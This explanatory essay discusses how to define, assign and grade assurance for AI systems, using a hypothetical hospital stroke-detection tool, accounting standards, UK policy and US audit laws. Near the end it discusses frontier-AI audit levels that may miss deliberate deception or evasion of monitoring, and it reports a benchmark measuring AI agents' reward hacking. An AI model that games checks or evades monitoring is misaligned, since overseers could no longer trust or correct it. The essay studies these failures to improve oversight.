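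The group's practical advice is more useful than this definition. A team first defines the problem with the people who have a stake in it, such as managers, developers, testers and end users. It chooses what to measure and describes the conditions in which the system will operate. Then it plans a sequence of tests, which may begin with the model's raw outputs, continue through simulations and end with real users using the full system. After running the tests and analysing the results, the team monitors the system in service. A change of mission or an attack should trigger an independent reassessment.

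According to VT-ARC, not every system needs every kind of measurement, and a measure of ethics for healthcare will probably differ from one for warfare. Freeman and colleagues similarly note that a variance of 0.1 is far less serious in a revenue forecast than in a robot that performs open-heart surgery. These are large concessions, because the original definition required the same eight properties of "any intelligent system", whereas in the later work, which properties matter and how much depend on how the system is used.

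The most useful addition is the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which people have reason to expect a system to work. VT-ARC applies the idea at several levels. For the stroke tool, the hospital-level envelope would include the staff, their tasks and the scanner, while the data-level envelope would include image quality and the range of values in the scans.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, developed measurements for this purpose and applied them to predicting how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. Combinatorial testing checks which combinations of conditions a dataset contains. For example, scans might vary in three ways: the scanner is old or new; the patient is under 50, between 50 and 75, or over 75; and the patient kept still or moved. These give 16 possible pairs of conditions, such as "new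 scanner, moved". Suppose the vendor's archive includes every individual condition but has no scans of moving patients from the new scanner, and none of moving patients over 75. It then covers 14 of the 16 pairs. Confused elderly patients who can't keep still are common on a stroke ward, but tests on this archive don't measure how the model performs on them.

VT-ARC cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle. A long road test could include each factor many times without including all four at once. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) extends the approach to how a model might perform outside its envelope and how to know when it is leaving it. However, coverage depends on which conditions people thought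 to list, and a model may still handle a combination poorly even if the dataset contains it.

The group continued this work with three NIST researchers in *The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022), which argues that engineers have to quantify what a system can do, and the associated risks, across dimensions such as data quality, algorithm performance, security and explainability. The paper still uses the word "guarantees", but a buyer can compare a measured capability with a need. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) explains that consensus was still distant because people disagreed about what a quantitative assessment should include and most proposed regulation was qualitative. The hospital can use a number for "trustworthiness" only if it knows what the engineers measured and on which patients.

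### Turning words into claims

The alternative is to attach assurance to a specific claim in a stated context of use. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary does this, and so do teams when they break down the top-level claim of the Department of Defense framework. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, similarly counts the norms or standards that set an assessment's criteria among the core components of assurance.

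The context has to come from how people actually work. The University of York's *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment*, healthcare guidance, distinguishes "work-as-done" from "work-as-imagined". A vendor may imagine that a doctor opens each flag immediately, when one doctor covers three wards at night. Richard and colleagues suggest that for military AI agents, the first claim in an assurance case could be that testers have specified a bounded mission and bounded behaviour. They take the idea partly from automated driving, where engineers state the conditions under which a car should work and then test its abilities within them.

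A claim about the stroke tool needs a measure, a threshold and a population. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Word | Measure | Threshold | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | False alarms for each stroke that the tool flags | No more than 2 | Adults who have a brain scan on this hospital's night shift |
| Fair | Difference between the miss rates for women and men | No more than 5 percentage points | Adults with a confirmed stroke at this hospital |
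| Explainable | Share of people who understand, after reading a short notice, that a flag moves a scan up the queue and is not a diagnosis | At least 80% | Patients and relatives in the emergency department |

The tool would fail the claim for "valid". At the rates in the vendor's test, it would raise about six false alarms for each stroke it flagged on the night shift. To pass without missing more strokes, it would have to flag about 10% of stroke-free scans instead of 30%. The vendor now knows what to fix, which it could not have learned from the word "valid" alone.

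The claim for "fair" is harder to settle. Suppose the 100 strokes in the vendor's test came from 60 men and 40 women, and the tool missed three of the men's and four of the women's. The miss rates are 5% and 10%, so the tool just meets the threshold. But four misses in 40 are compatible with a long-run rate from about 3% to 24%. The test is therefore too small to support this claim, although it was large enough to support a rough claim about all patients. If the vendor had only described the tool as fair, it would not have had to discover this.

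"Explainable" could also mean that a doctor can find out why the tool flagged a particular scan. A suitable measure might be how often the area the tool highlights contains the blockage that radiologists find. A patient could understand the notice even if the highlighted areas were wrong. The hospital may need both claims, and writing them down shows that evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

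Turning a property into measurable claims loses some of its meaning. The word "fair" doesn't imply a limit of five percentage points, so someone has to choose one, and the choice affects people who may have had no part in it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* notes that suitable thresholds depend on how much risk a field will tolerate. A tool could also treat women and men equally and still do badly for patients with an unusual type of stroke. "Ethical" is even harder to convert, because any set of measurable claims is likely to leave out something that matters morally. The list of properties is useful for finding missing claims, but the hospital can check evidence only against the claims, so it should ask the vendor to assure those.

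### Datasets, models, systems and companies

The eight-property definition also combines claims about different objects. "Unbiased in its learning" is about how a model was produced, "fair to its users" is about what a system does to people, and a process that covers the whole lifecycle is something a company carries out. Evidence about one of these can support a claim about another only with further argument.

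If the object is a dataset, an assessor might ask where the scans came from, whether specialists agreed on which ones show a stroke, and which patients are absent. Large datasets need these checks too. Batarseh and colleagues point out that biases in data do not depend on sample size, so a million scans from one type of scanner may still be a poor basis for judging scans from another. Even a sound dataset does not guarantee a good model, so someone also has to test the model itself. In the pilot study *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that skewed data could make performance better or worse. Methods for identifying a model's most important features did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not necessarily remove it.

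For a model, the usual evidence is accuracy on data not seen in training. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) warns that relying on this figure can lead to overconfidence, because it assumes that future data will mostly resemble past data. Even an accurate figure covers only part of what happens in the hospital. Suppose the model flags 93% of strokes, the software delivers 96% of those flags on time, and the night doctor opens 85% of the delivered flags within an hour. If these steps are independent, about 76 of every 100 strokes get an early reading because of the tool. A claim that the system brings 90% of strokes to a doctor's attention within an hour would then be false, even though the model flags 93% of them.

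A system can also be safer than its model. If a radiologist later reads every scan and finds six of the seven strokes that the model missed, the hospital overlooks only one stroke in 100, although the early warning failed for all seven. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) describes safety as a property of the whole system that depends on its context, and shows how technical, human and social defences can stop a model's error from causing harm. So a bad result for the model doesn't settle the claim about the system either. If another hospital installs the same tool but has no radiologist reading every scan, the first hospital's evidence about overlooked strokes doesn't apply there.

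A claim can also be about a company's management process, for example that the vendor investigates every reported miss within five days and retests the tool before each update. An assessor would look at records and interview staff, and might never run a scan through the tool. This evidence matters because, as Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps* argues for automated driving, technical measures alone cannot reduce the risks of complex systems to a tolerable level. Human factors, operating procedures and safety management also contribute. Good management can give the hospital some reason to expect the vendor to handle next year's update competently, which no test of the current version can do.

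But a company can investigate every miss on time and still sell a tool that misses too many strokes, so a certificate for its management system doesn't establish the tool's miss rate. A good test result also doesn't show what the vendor will do when the tool starts to fail, because a careless company may produce one good version and then ruin it with an update.

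## Deciding who must be convinced and who may give the assurance

The vendor and the hospital may agree on which claim to check, for example that the stroke tool misses fewer than 10% of strokes on the night shift, but disagree about who should check it. The vendor's engineers already believe the claim. The hospital could take their word for it, test the tool itself or rely on an outsider's opinion. Engineers' definitions of assurance allow all three. Accountants' definitions are stricter about who checks and for whom, and governments have borrowed much of the accountants' language for AI.

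### The accountant's five elements

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), is an international standard that accountants use for checking things other than a company's past finances, such as its carbon emissions. In an "assurance engagement", a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion, which should raise the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". The responsible party is whoever answers for the thing being examined, here the vendor. The practitioner is the assessor, and the intended users are the relying parties. A vendor that has convinced only itself has not given assurance in this sense, however good its evidence is.

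ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements that every engagement must have.

| Element | For the stroke tool | What makes it hard to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | The vendor, an independent assessor and the hospital | Patients depend on the result but will probably never see the report |
| Appropriate subject matter, which people can identify and measure consistently | The current version of the tool, on this hospital's night shift | The next update changes it |
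| Suitable criteria | A limit on missed strokes and another on false alarms | No agreed standard sets the limits |
| Sufficient appropriate evidence | Results on fresh scans, and records of which scans the vendor used in training | The vendor holds the records |
| A written report | An opinion on whether the tool met the limits, and the basis for it | Little, once the other four are in place |

Criteria are probably the hardest to supply. Under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A limit on missed strokes is relevant, but it isn't complete without a limit on false alarms. It isn't neutral if the vendor chose it after seeing its test results. "Treats patients fairly" isn't reliable, because assessors could choose different measures of fairness. Evidence is also difficult to get, but a hospital with money and a cooperative vendor can usually get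 more. A hospital can write its own criteria, though it then can't easily compare its result with another hospital's.

Under the standard, an accountant who finds unsuitable criteria before starting must discuss the problem with the client and, if nothing changes, turn the work down unless the law requires it. An accountant following this rule would refuse to report on whether the stroke tool is "trustworthy" until somebody had specified what that means.

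The standard also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which someone else does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. For the stroke tool, attestation might mean confirming that the vendor ran 500 scans and counted 93 flags among the 100 strokes, which the assessor could do without running the tool. A direct engagement would mean running the tool on scans that the assessor chose. A buyer who reads only "independently assured" can't tell which kind of engagement took place.

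The three parties don't have to belong to three different organisations. ICAEW accepts an engagement in which a company's managers are the responsible party, its board is the user, and only the practitioner comes from outside. Such a report may be very useful to the board, but customers may never read it.

### How the British government took the model over

CDEI's 2021 roadmap copied the five elements almost unchanged, replacing the written report with a "conclusion". CDEI explained that accountants had set out the requirements of a robust process most clearly, and that similar roles existed in cyber security and product safety. But it loosened the model in two ways. It said evidence would "often" come through an independent third party, which made independence usual rather than necessary. It also counted advisory and training services among the products of a mature assurance industry, whereas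 ISAE 3000 excludes consulting.

By 2024 the UK government defined assurance more briefly, as the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating" the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means collecting data on how a system works and performs, and documents about its design and management. Evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, for example against benchmarks in standards. Communicating may mean a report, a dashboard or, in the longer term, a certificate.

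This definition no longer requires a third party. A vendor that tests its own tool and shows its managers the results on a dashboard seems to satisfy it. This breadth is reasonable because much useful checking happens inside companies, and a small firm may be unable to afford outside checks. But the definition does not clearly cover unfavourable findings. The guide describes techniques that help organisations "communicate that their systems are trustworthy", whereas an accountant must be free to conclude that the figures are wrong. The government presumably meant the degree of trustworthiness, whether high or low, and the definition would be better if it included those words.

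The UK government's 2025 roadmap returns to emphasising third parties, giving them a particularly important role in assurance, partly because the public cares as much about who does the assuring as about how they do it. Developers and deployers can still carry out assurance themselves.

Economic growth was a motive from the start. In 2021 CDEI pointed to the British cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 people and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019, and suggested that AI assurance could also become a significant industry. The 2025 roadmap put the British market at 524 companies, about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024. It projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The roadmap also mentions an estimate of only 161 British assurance firms, which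 suggests that the size of the market depends heavily on what counts as assurance. The government also hopes that assurance will speed up the adoption of AI. This is reasonable if most systems are sound, but assessors who do their job properly will sometimes slow adoption down.

The UK government's roadmap acknowledged problems with quality in the AI assurance market. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

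Assurance firms also struggled to find people who understood all three of machine learning, law and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors also need to judge a system's wider effects on society, and that firms trained them in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

Access to information was a further problem. An assessor may need to know the limits of a system's intended use, its training data and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, how the developer monitors and changes it, and how the company manages it. Some customers keep this information confidential, and others never recorded it. Still others might share more than the assessor needs and put their own security at risk.

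The government considered certifying assurance processes, accrediting assurance firms, and certifying or registering individual professionals. It chose to begin with professionals and thought the other two options premature, partly because certifying a process might imply a consensus about good practice that did not exist. It planned a consortium that would draft a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, help develop a list of necessary skills, and map the information that each kind of assessor needs. Auditors might be the first to get a professional certificate. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first round of applications due in spring 2026.

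### Assurance as a contrast to audit

The British roadmap treats auditing as one specialism within assurance. Kim and colleagues base their framework on three ways assurance differs from audit: it covers process as well as outcomes, continues throughout a system's life, and aims more at improvement than at finding fault.

They then set five requirements for a good assurance process:

- It should examine both process and outcomes.
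- It should cover every stage, from the decision to use AI at all to monitoring after release, and everyone involved, including people whom the system affects.
- Its instructions should be clear enough for an assessor to follow. Many existing frameworks offer only broad principles.
- It should lead to concrete recommendations.
- There should be evidence that it is usable and effective. An earlier review found not even suggestive evidence of this for about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI.

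In their framework, an outside assessor interviews the organisation's leaders, the system's designers, developers and deployers, its end users and members of affected communities. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then uses a long table of good practices to rate the process and the outcome separately at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for a system that the assessor could not evaluate because access was inadequate. This is sensible, because it means a vendor can't avoid a bad grade by withholding its records.

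Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first, at a large private firm, tagged business documents so that staff could process them faster. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that business leaders had pushed for the tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the intended users, and the tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The users disliked the tool, and the firm never deployed it.

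The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and was still in testing. The seven people interviewed about it included three end users. One of them wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. That user also had trouble answering the assessors' questions and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects.

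Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then watched a ten-minute presentation of the framework and commented on it. Most thought it comprehensive and expected professionals to find it easy to use. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three warned that differences in assessors' skill or judgement could lead to errors. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better.

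The interviews showed that even a perfectly accurate tagging tool could have failed because nobody wanted it, which a test of outputs would have missed. But the trials tested only half of the first contrast. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance figures or documents behind either system, so they have yet to show that their method can assess outcomes. They had also used the first trial to design the table of practices, so that trial is weak evidence that the table works. The experts, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, judged a description of the framework and did not use it. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They also disclose that PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsors the research centre that funded part of the work.

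The contrast between audit and assurance fits accounting practice poorly. Kim and colleagues say that in accounting an audit checks a company's records, while assurance examines how the company produced them. But the full title of ISAE 3000 refers to "Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information", which makes sense only if audits are themselves assurance engagements. Accountants also examine processes in their other checks. In the more demanding of the standard's two grades of engagement, the practitioner must evaluate the controls over how the client prepared its information, and sometimes test whether those controls work.

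Accountants would object most to the aim of improvement, because they keep consulting separate from assurance, and with good reason. If an assessor tells the vendor to raise the stroke tool's flagging threshold to 0.7 and returns six months later to judge the tool, the assessor is judging their own advice. The framework expects assessors to return to check whether the organisation followed their recommendations, and to revise those recommendations if necessary. Two of the six experts wanted an ongoing partnership. An assessor can safely point out that nobody has set a limit on false alarms, but choosing the limit is riskier, and designing the fix is riskier still.

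Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for end-to-end reviews much like theirs. Their contrast between audit and assurance usefully describes two services a buyer might want, but those words alone won't distinguish the services in a contract.

### Who should do the checking

A developer loses sales if a test goes badly. The stroke tool's vendor could pick easy scans, or run the test five times and report the best result, even without intending to deceive. An outsider with no stake in the sale has less reason to do so. This is why Kim and colleagues prefer third parties, although they say that developers and customers can use their framework too. Accountants sometimes also use the word "assurance" for in-house work. ISAE 3000, for example, describes internal audit as a function that "performs assurance and consulting activities", but it doesn't allow anyone to present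 such work as an independent engagement.

An independent assessor is only useful if they can see the evidence. The developer's engineers can look up which scans went into training, but an outsider has to ask, and Kim and colleagues observe that third parties often get little access to outcomes unless the law requires it. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must normally refuse an engagement if the client's restrictions would make a conclusion impossible. Refusing protects the accountant's reputation but leaves the hospital with no report. Secure enclaves, computing environments where evaluators can examine a system without exposing confidential material, may help. The UK government describes a pilot in which its AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined built such enclaves.

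Expertise is also split between different people. The vendor's engineers know the tool but may not know how to test their own assumptions. A general auditor can examine evidence but can't read a brain scan, and a signature from a well-known accounting firm is worth little if nobody on the team could have spotted a badly labelled scan. ISAE 3000 deals with this by letting the practitioner bring in an expert, such as a neuroradiologist. The practitioner must check that the expert is competent and objective, and must personally understand enough to take responsibility for the conclusion.

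Someone also has to pay for the assurance. A thorough test might cost £100,000, which is a lot for one hospital, but a vendor with 50 customers could commission it once and recover £2,000 from each. Having the vendor pay is therefore efficient, but it gives the assessor a reason to please the company whose product it is examining. Hospitals could avoid this by sharing the cost and choosing the assessor together, though each would be tempted to let the others pay.

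The hospital can do some of the testing itself. It might run the tool for a few months with the flags hidden from doctors, then compare them with the radiologists' findings. If it scans 10,000 patients a year and 5 in 100 have had a stroke, it will see 100 strokes in about ten weeks. This second-party test uses the hospital's own patients and scanner, and the vendor can't choose the cases. But the test can't show what the vendor will change in the next update.

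For most purchases, it is probably best for the developer to supply most of the evidence and for someone else to control the parts that are easiest to manipulate, especially the choice of test cases, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Requiring a third party for everything would tie up scarce experts on systems that can do little harm. Relying on the developer's word alone makes sense when a buyer can easily discover and reverse a mistake, as with a tool that sorts holiday photographs, but not when the mistake could be a missed stroke.

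### "Independent" and "audit" in a statute

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its governor signed the law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York have similar laws but do not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the Illinois law's most significant departure from theirs.

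From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" is Section 10, though both law firms describe the audit as covering the whole act. Section 10 requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to publish reports on new models and to avoid misleading statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that had reported an incident late. The bill's history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment to the audit wording.

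Another section of the act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime if the state designates one. That regime would need independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, so "audit" seems to have a different scope in the two sections.

In both places, the developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, so a company with lax thresholds could receive a clean report, much as an unprofitable company can have accurate accounts. Section 10, however, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so someone auditing compliance with it may also have to check whether the company's public statements are true, or at least reasonable and made in good faith.

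The act defines "independent" in financial terms. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years. The auditor would receive the first fee whatever the report concludes, but an adverse report could put the next $8 million at risk. The section has no rule against changing auditors every year, and it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

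The act gives auditors stronger access rights than most voluntary arrangements do. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Levi and colleagues add that a developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

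This law also does not fit the contrast Kim and colleagues draw. The Illinois audit is mandatory and concerns compliance, as they would expect. But it examines a company's processes and internal controls more than any model's outcomes, and the report must include any recommendations for improvement.

### Voluntary audits and private certificates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is two pages long, much shorter than the Illinois act. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised internal controls on their models and an internal team to check those controls. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator",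 whose task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" gives the companies a wide choice. An accounting firm that reviews records would qualify, and presumably so would a laboratory that tests the controls by attacking the model. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, because staff may follow a monitoring procedure perfectly while the monitor misses most of what it should catch. The phrase "as intended" has the same weakness as the Illinois framework, because the company decides what it intends.

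The accord also uses "independent" to describe a committee of each company's own board, and this committee will receive the auditors' reports. None of the four commitments requires the companies to publish those reports. In ICAEW's terms, managers, board and auditor can still form a three-party relationship, but the party gaining confidence is the company's board rather than the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

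According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the AI companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. An accountant would want the criteria before accepting the work. The auditors can use the first weeks to learn how each company operates, but any conclusion they reach before the standards exist will rest on criteria that they or their clients have chosen.

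Accountants entered the market in October 2026. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the review as combining two existing schemes. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls at a company that provides services to others, and AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for AI agents.

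Sensiba (2026), a firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, says the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), another authorised auditor. This process examines the behaviour of a particular system more directly than anything the Illinois act requires.

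AIUC-1 certification is less independent than it sounds. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. The vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent to submit, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The article compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders answer that the company would lose money on its insurance if it certified bad agents.

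That reply is partly right, but it applies only to losses that AIUC insures. If a certified agent harms people who never claim, or the vendor buys no policy, AIUC keeps the certification fee and bears no loss. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who relies on an outside expert's tests must ask about interests that might affect the expert's objectivity. American accountants work to their own standards, but under a similar rule, an accountant relying on AIUC's test results would have to ask about its certification fees and its insurance business.

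ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, spreads these roles among more organisations. An international committee writes the standard, a certification body audits the company, and a national accreditation body checks the certification body. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies. The UK government reported in 2025 that UKAS was piloting accreditation for this work. The American accreditor ANAB has approved certification bodies for it, starting with Schellman. The company still pays its certifier, but no single organisation controls every step. However, the certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it provides less direct evidence about any particular product.

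If the hospital's contract requires only "an independent audit", the vendor could satisfy it with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate for a different product or an accountant's check of its calculations. The contract should instead require the vendor to pay for a test of the current version each year by an assessor the hospital chooses. It should require the test to use scans the vendor has never seen and apply limits written into the contract. It should also entitle the hospital to the full report, even if the findings are unfavourable.

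## Deciding how much confidence is enough, and for how long

Once the hospital has chosen an assessor, it still has to decide how thoroughly to have the stroke tool checked and how long to rely on the result. A more thorough check costs more and takes longer, and the vendor may release a new version before the check is finished. Several professions therefore offer different levels of assurance.

### What rises from one grade to the next

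Under ISAE 3000, accountants give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and can then state, for example, that the vendor has reported its miss rate fairly. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the reported rate is wrong. The practitioner must be independent in both cases, and the standard sets no percentage for either risk.

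The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product's security functions work as documented. By EAL4 they also examine source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a mathematical treatment of the design. Evaluators also imitate more capable attackers at the higher levels. But they examine only the protections the vendor claims, so a product at EAL4 may protect against fewer threats than one at EAL2.

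DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Rushby (2017) counts 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A, the highest level. Someone independent must check 5 of them at level D, 8 at C, 21 at B and 33 at A. The step from B to A adds only two objectives but 12 independent checks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced systems. It calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

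| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The system's outputs, through a programming interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | Secret training runs, and problems in anything they did not sample |
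| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Higher levels also require auditors to be more independent. At AAL-1 they only disclose conflicts of interest, whereas at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay them. The level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, so they could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

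*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced systems. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so the level of assurance that is realistic for these systems in the near term depends on the company's honesty.

Effort rises with the grade in all four schemes. Access clearly rises in the security and frontier AI schemes, and independence in the aviation and frontier AI schemes. None of the schemes converts a grade into a probability that the claim is true, so a buyer can't work out how much more likely a favourable finding at a higher grade should make it. Rushby similarly complains that it is unclear what is lost at the lower levels in aviation.

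### What a test without failures can establish

Repeated tests can at least quantify some claims. Suppose the hospital worries that the tool will attach a flag to the wrong patient's record. An assessor runs the tool on *n* scans and finds no mix-ups. If the true chance of a mix-up is *p* per scan, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

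| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* | Mix-ups a year at that bound, with 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | About 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0001% | 0.01, or one in a century |

The hospital would need 300 years to collect three million scans of its own. A single mix-up would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials.

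A confidence of 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same population as the scans the tool will process in use, and that the tool does not change. It also assumes that the assessor recognises every failure, fixes the number of trials in advance and reports every attempt. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 300 scans has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A vendor that runs five separate tests of this size has a 22% chance of getting at least one result with no failures to report.

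A change in the population can weaken the evidence more. Suppose one in five night scans reaches the hospital over a link from a small clinic, and the assessor tested none of these. The 300 clean trials still support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for the other scans, but they provide no evidence about the clinic's scans. The upper bound for the whole night shift is therefore about 21%.

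Dependence between trials matters just as much. An assessor might produce three million trials by varying the brightness and angle of 300 patients' scans. But if mix-ups come from something in the patient's record, such as a duplicated name, all 10,000 versions of a patient's scan will succeed or fail together. The assessor then has only 300 independent trials, so the bound is 1% rather than one in a million.

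Tests alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some systems need. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows this for airliners, where catastrophic failures should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. With no other information about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* without one. Engineers would therefore need about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years.

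Regulators approve airliners anyway because engineers have other reasons for confidence. If the design and its analysis make them 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, *n* hours without failure can justify expecting about 10*n* more. Engineers can also begin with a few aircraft and use each month of safe service to justify the next. On these assumptions, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. A learned model has no readable design to support that initial confidence, so its assessors have to rely more on testing and cautious early use.

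Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. In the vendor's test, the stroke tool missed seven strokes out of 100, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 13% on its miss rate. With 95% confidence, the test supports the claim that the tool misses fewer than 13% of strokes, but not the vendor's claim of fewer than 10%. A test on roughly 300 strokes could support the vendor's claim if the tool missed the same share.

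### What a cheating rate of 0.8% supports

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the check on a task without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs over 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, and several other companies' models cheated in 10% or more. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also runs private evaluations for AI companies.

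This result supports the claim that one version of one model rarely cheated in these scenarios, under Gray Swan's conditions. It also supports the claim that the model cheated less often than models with double-digit rates, because they faced the same test. Whether the result shows that it is more honest than Claude Opus 5.5 depends on the number of runs, which neither the press release nor TechRadar gives. If the model cheated in 8 of 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 0.35% to 1.6%. If it cheated in 1 of 125, the interval is about 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes Claude Opus 5.5's score.

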